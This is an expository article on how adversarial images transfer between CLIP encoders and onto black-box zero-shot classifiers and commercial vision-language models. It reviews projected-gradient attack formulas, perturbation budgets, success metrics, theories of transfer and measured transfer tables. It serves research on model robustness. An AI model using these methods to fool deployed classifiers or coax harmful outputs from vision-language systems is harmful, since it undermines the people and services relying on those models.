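# Transfer of adversarial images between CLIP encoders and to black-box zero-shot classifiers

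## CLIP classifiers and what a transferred attack is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training an image neural network and a text neural network together so that they map a picture and a fitting description to nearby points in a shared vector space. OpenAI published the method and the first trained models in 2021, and other groups have since released dozens more. Anyone can download one and use it to sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. Many larger systems that describe pictures or answer questions about them also use a CLIP network to process the images.

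An adversarial image is altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker computes the alteration using a model's weights. The image, or the attack, transfers if a second model, whose weights the attacker did not use, also misclassifies the image. This often happens between CLIP models. How often depends on the two models, the size of the alteration and, to a surprising degree, how the experimenter defines success.

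### From captions to a classifier

The encoder, or backbone, is the network that turns an image into a vector, called the image's embedding. A text encoder does the same for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The texts came with the images, so nobody had to label them. A batch of N pairs allows N² image-text matches, of which N are right. Each training step raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) of the embeddings in the right matches and lowers it in the N² − N wrong ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gave over a billion wrong matches.

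A trained CLIP model becomes a classifier once the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The model assigns the image to the class whose text embedding is closest:

predicted class = argmaxⱼ cos( f(x), g(tⱼ) )

Here x is the image, f the image encoder, tⱼ the text for class j and g the text encoder. This is zero-shot classification: the model has had no training on the task. To get probabilities, one multiplies every similarity by a scale s, which the model learned in training, and applies the softmax function:

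pⱼ = exp( s · cos( f(x), g(tⱼ) ) ) / Σₖ exp( s · cos( f(x), g(tₖ) ) )

Radford and colleagues capped s at 100, because larger values made training unstable.

Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to the "cat" text and 0.24 to the "dog" text. Multiplying by 100 gives 27 and 24. The softmax depends only on the difference, 3, and e³ is about 20, so the odds are 20 to 1 and the probabilities are about 95% and 5%. The answer looks confident, but the similarities differ by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. An attacker who lowers the first similarity by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02 changes the answer to "dog", with a probability of about 73%.

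The same margin is also small when measured as an angle. If the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9 (an invented figure), the image embedding lies less than four degrees from the boundary between the two classes. An attacker can cross that boundary by turning the embedding slightly in the right direction, without making the photograph resemble a dog in any full sense.

The boundary also depends on choices made outside the image encoder, namely which classes the user lists and how the user words them. Radford and colleagues tested wording on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. An attacker will often know neither the list nor the wording, so many attacks on CLIP ignore the classes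 and work on the image embedding.

### The open checkpoints

A name such as ViT-B/32 gives only the architecture. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares and processes them as a sequence. The B is a size class. *EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) lists 86 million parameters for the image encoder of a B/16 and 304 million for that of an L/14. The 32 is the patch size, the side of each square in pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide becomes 7 × 7 = 49 squares. A ViT-L/14 cuts the same image into 256. Two ViT-B/32 models from different training runs have different weights, so they are different checkpoints and, for an attacker, different models.

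OpenAI's checkpoints include five ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three ViTs (B/32, B/16 and L/14). L/14 also comes in a version for 336-pixel images. Radford and colleagues built the training set by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI never released the set. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications have relied on open substitutes, especially those from the non-profit LAION.

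*LAION-400M* (2021) describes the first of these, a set of 400 million links to images with their captions, which LAION took from the public web archive Common Crawl and filtered using CLIP itself. Its successor, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion pairs. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used the open-source code OpenCLIP to train models on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, the 2.32 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. They used the same ViT designs as OpenAI, added the larger H/14 and g/14, and kept the training recipe close to the original apart from bigger batches. These models happen to be useful for research on transfer because a pair such as OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and the LAION-2B ViT-B/32 has the same architecture and a similar recipe but different weights and training data.

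Two later projects kept CLIP's training method but changed the data. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) gathered 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, fixed the training code, and compared ways of filtering the pairs. Their best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs, and a ViT-L/14 trained on these reached 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 points above OpenAI's ViT-L/14 trained with the same amount of compute. For MetaCLIP, described in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Meta tried to reconstruct OpenAI's data selection. Meta started from a list of concepts derived from CLIP's and drew a subset of Common Crawl balanced over them, first of 400 million pairs and then of a billion.

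EVA-CLIP, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 1.6 billion image-text pairs from LAION-2B and 0.4 billion from COYO-700M, another open dataset. Sun and colleagues initialized its text encoder with weights from OpenAI's CLIP or OpenCLIP, and its image encoder with weights from their earlier EVA models.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, differs most from the original CLIP. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) replaced the comparison between all the texts in a batch with a loss that treats each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. The loss uses the score t · cos + b, where the model learns both the scale t and the bias b. The training data are English pairs from WebLI, a private Google collection that *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025)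 puts at 10 billion images with text in over 100 languages. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), classification usually applies a softmax to the class scores. Because b is the same for every class, it cancels out, so the zero-shot rule above also holds for SigLIP.

### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and weights of the target model, which is the model they want to fool. They can therefore compute gradients, which show the direction to change each pixel to make the model's answer worse. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the architecture nor the weights. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attacks into two kinds, based on where the missing information comes from.

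A query-based attack uses the target model's outputs to work out how to change the image. The attacker submits an image, looks at the output, adjusts the image and submits it again, often very many times. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes an attack of this kind that sees only the predicted label, and tests it on a CLIP ViT-L/14. The attack also uses ordinary ImageNet classifiers to help choose where to search, so a single attack can combine queries with transfer.

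In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial image using one or more surrogates, which are open models whose gradients the attacker can compute, and sends only the finished image to the target model. Huang and colleagues consider this a more practical threat than an attack that relies on a long series of queries to the target, since those queries cost money and look suspicious.

An attack intended as a transfer attack may turn out to be white-box if the attacker happens to choose the victim's model as a surrogate. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, looked up the ten most downloaded zero-shot image classifiers on Hugging Face in June 2023 and found that a few were far more popular than the rest. Somebody who attacks the most popular checkpoint therefore has a fair chance of attacking the same weights that the victim runs.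 This is a real danger for deployed classifiers, but an experiment that allows it counts white-box success as transfer. Transfer figures are hard to interpret unless the surrogates have been checked for overlap with the victims. Huang and colleagues excluded from their surrogates every encoder they tested on, including those inside the larger vision-language models they tested.

### Computing the perturbation

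The attacker wants a perturbation δ, a set of numbers added to the pixels' colour values, that changes the embedding a lot and the picture very little. The usual limit on δ is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 allows each to move by up to 16 levels, about 6% of the range, and 8/255 allows half that. Some papers limit the overall length of δ instead. The ray-search paper, for instance, counts an attack as successful only if that length stays below about 12.3 for a 224-pixel image with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 8/255 would give a δ of about the same length.

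Most of the attacks in this field are variants of projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues described in 2017. It repeats one step:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε )

L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is a small step size. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by α. Clipping then brings any value that has passed the limit back to it. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the budget is 16 and the step is 1. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value climbs to 136 in sixteen steps and stays there, since each further step takes it to 137 and clipping brings it back. A second clipping, to the range from 0 to 255, keeps the result a valid image.

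Attack settings vary considerably. Inkawhich and colleagues ran 20 steps at a budget of 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 300 steps at the same budget, with an optimiser that also uses the size of the gradient. Huang and colleagues used a budget of 12/255 and computed a universal perturbation, a single δ to add to any image, which is harder than finding a new δ for each image.

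What remains is the choice of L. An untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong answer, pushes the embedding away from that of the clean image:

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )

Inkawhich and colleagues call this "Away From Start". It requires no class names or training data, and it works on any encoder that produces an embedding. When δ is zero, the similarity is 1, its maximum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Huang and colleagues avoid this by starting with a random δ.

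A targeted attack seeks a chosen answer and pulls the embedding towards a point v:

maximise cos( f(x + δ), v )

The point v can be the embedding of a text, such as "a photo of a dog", or of another image. Huang and colleagues use a text for their targeted perturbations, and Zhao and colleagues use an image. In a transfer attack, f is always the surrogate's encoder or an average over several surrogate encoders. The calculation doesn't use the target model, so experiments are needed to find out whether the target's embedding moves the same way.

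The first attacks on CLIP were white-box. In January 2021, a week after OpenAI presented the model, Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* used it to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 87.37% accuracy. Fort then altered images by following the gradient towards a wrong class name. Fewer than 100 steps typically gave that class a probability above 90%, while the picture still looked much the same. The altered images also matched related wordings. An airplane altered to be classified as "frog" was also classified as "toad" when Fort put that word on the list, and one altered to be classified as "deer" matched a roundabout description of an animal with antlers, although such long descriptions worked less reliably. The attack had thus moved the image into a region of the embedding space where related texts lie,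 and had not merely exploited a quirk of one word. These tests used only one model, so they do not show whether the attack transfers to another.

### What counts as a success

The simplest measure for a zero-shot classifier is accuracy after attack, the share of altered images that the target model still classifies correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Inkawhich and colleagues report it alongside measures of how well the altered images evade a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy after attack is hard to interpret without the accuracy on clean images, since a model that starts at 50% has less accuracy to lose than one that starts at 90%.

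Huang and colleagues therefore define attack success rate as the relative loss of accuracy, (clean − attacked) / clean, so a fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 50% to 25% both count as 50%. The same formula conveniently works for other scores, such as caption quality, but the term then covers quite different kinds of damage. Other researchers use only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The ray-search paper uses 1,000 images that CLIP and all five of its surrogates classified correctly, which excludes images that are difficult for these models.

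For targeted attacks, one can measure success without classes, using the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered image and the target, both computed by the target model. Zhao and colleagues use this measure to compare surrogates. It shows partial progress that a class label would hide, but it has no natural threshold for success. In the cat-and-dog example, an attack might move the photograph's embedding much closer to that of a particular dog picture, but the classifier would still label the photograph "cat" if the text similarities were 0.26 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog".

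Models that answer in sentences need another test. Zhao and colleagues give a language model the target model's description of the altered image, and the language model scores how well it fits the target image's content. A score above 0.3 counts as a success, which is a low threshold. They also count keywords that people had assigned to the target image, and report the share of attacks in which the description matches at least a quarter of them, at least half, or all. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) instead uses CLIP to compare image and caption, and counts a success when the similarity falls below the mean for unaltered images. This threshold is generous because, if the clean similarities are spread evenly around their mean, half of the unaltered images also fall below it, and an attack that did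 nothing would score about 50%. The paper also averages success over fixed thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, which makes the result depend less on any one of them.

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. An attacker takes 100 photographs, none of them of dogs, and alters each to bring its embedding closer to that of a dog picture. The target model classified 80 of the photographs correctly before the attack. Afterwards it classifies 32 correctly and labels 12 as "dog". A captioning system built on the same encoder then describes all 100.

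| Measure | Result for the same attack |
|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | 32% |
| Relative loss of accuracy | 60% |
| Images labelled "dog" | 12% |
| Mean similarity to the target picture | 0.46, up from 0.31 |
| Captions that a judge scores above 0.3 | 25% |
| Captions with every keyword | 4% |

A paper on untargeted attacks could fairly report a 60% success rate here, and a paper on targeted attacks could report 12%. Counting every error would give 68%, but that includes 20 photographs that were already misclassified before the attack.

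Success rates vary just as widely in real results. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on OpenAI's o3, a model that can reason over images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases when a language model judged the result, but in only 23% when every keyword had to match.

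## Why an image made on one encoder can fool another

An attacker who computes a perturbation on a surrogate model assumes that the target model will respond similarly to the same pixel changes. For small changes, one can calculate how similar the two responses must be.

### Gradient agreement

Let m(x) be the target model's margin on an image x, meaning its similarity to the correct class text minus its similarity to the closest wrong one. The classifier is right as long as m is positive. For a small perturbation δ,

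m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the margin with respect to colour value i. An attacker who has the target's weights does best by moving every value by the full budget ε against the sign of gᵢ, which lowers the margin by ε Σ|gᵢ|. In a transfer attack, the attacker has only the surrogate's gradient hᵢ and must use its signs instead:

drop in margin ≈ ε Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ)

The i-th value adds ε|gᵢ| to the drop if gᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign, and subtracts ε|gᵢ| if their signs differ.

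A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the target's gradient has a size of 0.00001 at every value and that the margin is 0.03, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example.

| Budget | Signs that agree | Drop in margin | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% (white-box) | 0.047 | Yes |
| 8/255 | 55% | 0.005 | No |
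| 16/255 | 70% | 0.038 | Yes |

With 55% agreement, 45% of the values work against the attacker, which leaves only a tenth of the white-box drop. To cross the margin, the attacker would need about 82% agreement at 8/255, but only 66% at 16/255. Even 55% is far from chance, because random noise of the same size would typically change the margin by about 0.0001, roughly a fortieth of the drop at 55% agreement.

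In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived the general form of this argument. If the budget limits the overall length of δ, the transferred effect divided by the white-box effect equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The table somewhat understates transfer, because real gradients vary in size and their signs tend to agree where both are large. If the gradient values of the two models behaved like correlated normal variables, 55% agreement would correspond to a cosine of 0.16, and the attacker would keep 16% of the white-box drop instead of 10%. At 70% agreement, the attacker would keep 59% instead of 40%.

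In this analysis, a target with large gradients is also easier to fool, whatever the surrogate. Attacks transfer poorly from a surrogate whose loss surface would change a lot if it were retrained on a fresh sample of data. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularized surrogates typically transferred better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also links transfer to smoothness and gradient similarity, in deeper image networks. Training the surrogate in the same way as the target made their gradients more alike, but surrogates trained specifically for smoothness still worked best. Neither study used CLIP models.

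### Where the linear approximation fails

Ten small steps produce a different image from one large step because the margin is not linear across the whole budget, so the gradient's signs change along the way. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at 16/255 and measured the share of altered images that each model misclassified. One full step fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, and ten small steps fooled it on 99.6%. When the altered images were shown to another network, VGG-16, the order was reversed, and the single step fooled it on 54.6% and the ten steps on 36.5%. So the gradient at the clean image is a rather poor guide even to the surrogate's own behaviour at that distance, and an attack that follows the surrogate's curves closely exploits features peculiar to that model.

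*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) measured gradients across tens of surrogate–victim pairs and found that the two models' gradients grew less alike after the first few iterations of a multi-step attack. Gradient agreement measured on clean images is therefore likely to overstate the agreement a 300-step attack can use.

The first-order formula doesn't apply at all to the untargeted attack on the image embedding, whose gradient is zero at the clean image. The leading term is then quadratic:

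1 − cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) ≈ ½ ‖Jδ‖²

J is the matrix of derivatives of the unit-length embedding with respect to the pixels. The attack searches for pixel patterns to which the surrogate's embedding is unusually sensitive, and it transfers if the target's embedding is sensitive to them too.

None of this explains why separately trained networks should agree, and recent theory still tends to assume that they do. For example, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that its matching method beats a simpler one on the victim model after a single gradient step, but the proof assumes a condition on gradients across the two models.

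### Shared fragile features

The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has chosen the worst allowed perturbation:

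useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse what it indicates. Standard training rewards only a feature's correlation with the class, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same faint textures, so a perturbation that reverses them for one network will also reverse them for the other.

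In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as some other class t, and then labelled it t. To a person, the training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 63.3% accuracy when t was chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the classes in ordinary images.

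To connect this to transfer, they trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones whose normally trained versions were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. The theory predicts this pattern, but five architectures is a small sample.

The replies narrowed the claim without overturning it. Gabriel Goh showed that some robust information leaks into the random-label set and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. The leak can't explain a second version of the experiment, in which t depended on the original class in a fixed way. There, relying on the visible features would give the wrong answer, yet the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not transfer and from which a network cannot learn to classify, so some perturbations exploit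 only the quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and see it as support for their claim, because the perturbations without useful features are also the ones that fail to transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, so a perturbation that looks like noise may still relate to visible content.

CLIP training has no class labels, but it creates the same incentive, because any image pattern that helps pick out the right caption lowers the loss, whether or not a person can see it. If the theory extends to CLIP, two checkpoints trained on similar web data should share fragile features even if one is a ResNet and the other a ViT, and transfer should weaken as the training data diverge. A photograph pushed towards "dog" on the surrogate should also move towards "dog" on the target, rather than towards an arbitrary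 wrong answer. Fort's airplane, which matched "toad" as well as "frog", shows this kind of directed error, but only on the model under attack.

A recent result suggests that much of the similarity an image gains on an ordinary CLIP model does not come from shared features. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, altered images to match a target text on six encoders, then tested whether independent supervised models could detect the target. For ordinary CLIP, the correlation between an image's gain in similarity on the attacked encoder and the supervised models' evidence of the target was consistent with zero. For encoders trained to resist attack, it was between 0.24 and 0.51. At all three budgets tested, images altered on any of the encoders produced less evidence of the target than a 50% blend with a real picture of it. Because the independent models were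 supervised, the result leaves open whether CLIP models could still share fragile features with one another. But a high score on the surrogate is weak evidence that the perturbation contains anything another kind of model would recognize.

### Similar representations

It is tempting to suppose that an attack transfers whenever two encoders represent images similarly. The relation is looser than that, in both directions.

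Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks can transfer between networks whose internal representations don't have similar coordinates. Suppose a network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation. Transforming φ(x) by an invertible matrix and changing w to compensate gives a new network with identical outputs, so every attack on the pixels works equally well on both. The argument also applies to CLIP. If the same rotation turns one model's image and text embeddings into another's, the two models have the same cosines and therefore the same pixel gradients.

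An attack on the representation itself transfers much less well. If an attacker finds the best offset to add to one network's internal vector and adds the same numbers in a copy of the network whose vectors have been randomly rotated, the average size of the effect falls to about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions in the vector. For H = 768 that is 3%, and the effect is as likely to help the target as to harm it. Gupta and colleagues use this to explain why images optimized to make one vision-language model give harmful answers often fail on another. The image reaches the language model as a change to internal vectors, and such images transferred only between models whose vectors were closely aligned.

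Similarity isn't sufficient either. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two networks on the same images by asking whether the images that lie close together in one representation also do so in the other:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

X and Y hold the two networks' centred features, with one row per image. The CKA score is 1 for representations that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared CKA with transfer rates among 20 convolutional networks. CKA did not correlate consistently with transfer rates across networks for any attack, and it did not correlate at all for the ResNet and RegNet families. A decision tree predicted the rates for some attacks with over 90% accuracy, but nearly all of those rates were close to 93%,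 so predicting the average would also have done well. The CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, so this is a weak test of whether very similar networks share attacks.

A more basic reason to expect only a loose relation between CKA and transfer is that CKA compares features on a set of ordinary photographs, whereas transfer depends on how the features change when the pixels change. Two encoders can represent every photograph in the sample similarly and still have quite different gradients there. The same problem affects measures based on nearest neighbours, which *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) uses for a similar hypothesis about language models.

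A guarantee of transfer therefore has to cover the altered images as well. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which concerns attacks on robot-control models, assumes that the target's features are a linear map A of the surrogate's features plus an error, and that the error changes by at most η between the clean and the altered image. It follows that

target's shift ≥ σ_min(A) × surrogate's shift − η

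where σ_min(A), the smallest singular value of A, is the least by which the map stretches any direction. This is a sound inequality but often an empty one for CLIP. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has 768-dimensional embeddings and its ViT-B/32 has 512, so a linear map from the larger to the smaller must flatten at least 256 directions completely. The guaranteed shift is then zero, even if the actual shift is large.

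The most encouraging evidence for a link between encoder similarity and transfer is indirect. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured CKA between two CLIP surrogates and the image encoders of two open multimodal models, and found that similarity did not peak at the final layers. They then attacked a block of late layers instead of only the last one. In an intermediate version of their attack, this change alone raised average success on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2% with a perturbation limit of 16/255. A language model judged success from the captions. The result fits the idea that similar layers carry more transferable signal, but Nie and colleagues did not test an equally large block of less similar layers, so the gain may come from attacking more layers at once.

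### Surrogates as a sample of models

An attacker who can't tell which surrogate resembles the target can attack several together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, analyse this as a sampling problem. Imagine a population of models, and let x* be the altered image with the lowest average loss L over all of them, where a low loss means that the models give the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker has only T surrogates and finds x̂, the image with the lowest average loss over those. If the surrogates are independent draws from the population, and x̂ approaches x* as T grows, then

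x̂ − x* shrinks in proportion to 1/√T

L(x̂) − L(x*) shrinks in proportion to 1/T

Each surrogate's gradient is the population's gradient plus a deviation of its own. The average of T independent deviations shrinks as 1/√T, like the sampling error in an opinion poll, and so does the typical distance from the population's minimum. The loss is roughly quadratic near that minimum, so the loss gap shrinks as the square of the distance. Going from 4 surrogates to 16 halves the typical distance and quarters the gap.

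These rates don't determine L(x*) itself. If no perturbation within the budget fools most of the population, adding surrogates won't produce one. The proof also sets the gradient to zero at both minima. This is generally wrong when the best image lies at the edge of the budget, and attacks tend to push many pixel values to that edge. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the theorem puts the gap at about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. With D = 150,528 and T = 12, that is over 6,000, while the losses in the experiments ran from about 0 to 10, so the formula can't be describing ensembles of that size.

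The theorem also assumes independent sampling, which Liu and colleagues concede does not hold even for their ordinary classifiers, because all of them were trained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem only as a sign of convergence, and the success rates they measured grew with the logarithm of T. CLIP checkpoints are no closer to independent samples. Of the 12 they used as surrogates, seven were trained on LAION-2B and three on DataComp-1B. Checkpoints also share architectures, training code and sometimes initial weights, as with EVA-CLIP.

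Averaging over surrogates helps less when their deviations are correlated. If every pair of deviations has correlation r, averaging over T surrogates reduces the deviations as much as averaging over T / (1 + (T − 1)r) independent ones. With an illustrative r of 0.3, 12 checkpoints are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, and no number of checkpoints would be equivalent to more than 3.3. The attacker converges on what the available checkpoints have in common, including any quirks of LAION-2B. Exploiting those quirks helps against a victim trained on LAION-2B but hurts against one trained on other data.

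The theorem also requires the target to belong to the same population as the surrogates. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) drops this requirement and gives surrogates and targets separate distributions. The expected loss on the targets is then the loss on the surrogates plus a transfer gap, and the paper bounds that gap by a measure of how differently models from the two distributions respond to adversarial images. Using separate distributions more realistically describes an attack on a commercial model with private training data, but an attacker can't calculate the bound without access to the target models.

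## Measured transfer from one CLIP encoder to another

The simplest way to measure transfer is to attack one checkpoint in a pool and test the altered images on all the others. Two groups have done this for CLIP. They used different attacks and measures but largely agree on which pairs of models share adversarial images. A third group has compared ResNets with ViTs.

### Eight checkpoints under an untargeted attack

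In 2023, Inkawhich and colleagues ran an early systematic test of transfer between CLIP encoders. They used eight checkpoints: OpenAI's ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14, LAION's ViT-B/32, L/14 and H/14, and two LAION models built on ConvNeXt, a newer kind of convolutional network, in sizes L and XXL. Each ViT served in turn as the only surrogate, while the ConvNeXts served only as targets. They ran their untargeted "Away From Start" attack for 20 steps with a budget of 16/255.

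The four classification tasks were OxfordPets (breeds of cat and dog), Food101 (dishes), and two subsets of ImageNet with 20 and 100 classes. Inkawhich and colleagues altered every test image, including those that a model already misclassified. The table gives the remaining zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the seven checkpoints other than the surrogate. The first row is the average for all eight checkpoints on clean images.

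| Surrogate | OxfordPets | Food101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.6 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 88.0 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 49.9 | 17.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI B/16 | 46.1 | 13.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| OpenAI L/14 | 57.6 | 19.7 | 69.6 | 56.0 |
| LAION B/32 | 31.6 | 13.6 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| LAION L/14 | 19.4 | 7.2 | 45.2 | 30.2 |
| LAION H/14 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 39.8 | 26.6 |

On OxfordPets, adversarial images made with a single OpenAI surrogate cut average accuracy to between 46% and 58%, and those made with a single LAION surrogate cut it to between 16% and 32%. White-box attacks, which test the images on the same surrogate used to make them, were far stronger, leaving accuracy at no more than 7% on OxfordPets and 3.3% on ImageNet-100.

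The task affects transfer about as much as the surrogate does. With the same attack, budget and models, images made on OpenAI's L/14 left accuracy at 70% on ImageNet-20 but only 20% on Food101. This is probably because many of the 101 dishes look alike, so a small shift in the embedding is enough to change the label, whereas the 20 ImageNet classes are quite different and require a larger shift. A transfer rate for a zero-shot classifier is therefore hard to interpret without the list of classes.

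Five of the eight checkpoints were trained on LAION, so most of the targets were LAION-trained whichever model served as the surrogate. If shared training data helps transfer, this favours the LAION surrogates in the averages. It can't fully explain their advantage, because attacks on OpenAI's smaller ViTs also transferred better from LAION's L/14 than from OpenAI's L/14. On ImageNet-100, adversarial images made with LAION's L/14 reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's B/32 and B/16 to 35% and 20%, compared with 57% and 41% for images made with OpenAI's L/14.

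Accuracy also doesn't measure the attack's effect on the classifier's confidence. Inkawhich and colleagues added a detector that rejects an image if no class gets a high enough probability, and set its threshold to accept 95% of clean images. On OxfordPets, the detector rejected on average 90% of the images made on LAION's H/14 and 53% of those made on OpenAI's L/14. The targets still classified 58% of the L/14 images correctly, so at least a tenth of those images must have been labeled correctly but rejected.

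### Noise and smaller budgets

Inkawhich and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to 16/255 to the OxfordPets images to test whether noise alone would make a classifier fail. The noise had very little effect on accuracy, so the adversarial images cause errors because of the direction of their perturbation.

Accuracy at smaller budgets was measured only for an attack that used LAION's B/32 and H/14 together. At 8/255, this attack still greatly reduced the accuracy of both black-box targets, LAION's L/14 and the ConvNeXt-XXL. About half the budget was enough to damage the H/14, a white-box target here, as much as 16/255 damaged the black-box targets.

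The same factor of two appeared with a single surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked LAION's H/14 on ImageNet-20 and plotted the embeddings of the altered images in two dimensions. At 4/255, the altered images were mixed in with the clean ones. They formed a separate cluster at 8/255 in H/14's embedding space, but not until 16/255 in that of OpenAI's L/14. In the linear approximation, needing twice the budget means that the transferred perturbation keeps half of its white-box effect, but this is a rough estimate because the approximation is poor at such distances.

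### Individual pairs

Results for individual pairs vary widely around these averages. The next table gives the accuracy that remained on ImageNet-100 for every pair, in per cent, with white-box results in parentheses. CN stands for ConvNeXt.

| Surrogate | OpenAI B/32 | OpenAI B/16 | OpenAI L/14 | LAION B/32 | LAION L/14 | LAION H/14 | CN-L | CN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.0 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.2 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 91.1 |
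| OpenAI B/32 | (0.5) | 33.1 | 55.2 | 18.4 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI B/16 | 39.6 | (0.4) | 31.7 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| OpenAI L/14 | 56.8 | 41.3 | (3.3) | 62.8 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 64.7 |
| LAION B/32 | 7.2 | 24.3 | 46.8 | (0.2) | 39.6 | 46.8 | 53.0 | 66.2 |
| LAION L/14 | 35.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 36.0 | (1.4) | 18.6 | 35.8 | 45.6 |
| LAION H/14 | 34.1 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 35.9 | 13.2 | (1.3) | 31.1 | 37.3 |

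Adversarial images made on OpenAI's B/32 left LAION's B/32 with 18% accuracy and the ConvNeXt-XXL with 72%. The average of 51% would give an attacker a poor estimate for either encoder.

Transfer is not symmetric. The two L/14 models have the same architecture, yet images made on LAION's model reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's to 20%, while images made on OpenAI's model reduced the accuracy of LAION's to 51%. These are relative losses of 77% and 42%. The difference must come mainly from the surrogate, because the other four ViT surrogates reduced the two models to almost the same average accuracy, 37% for OpenAI's and 38% for LAION's.

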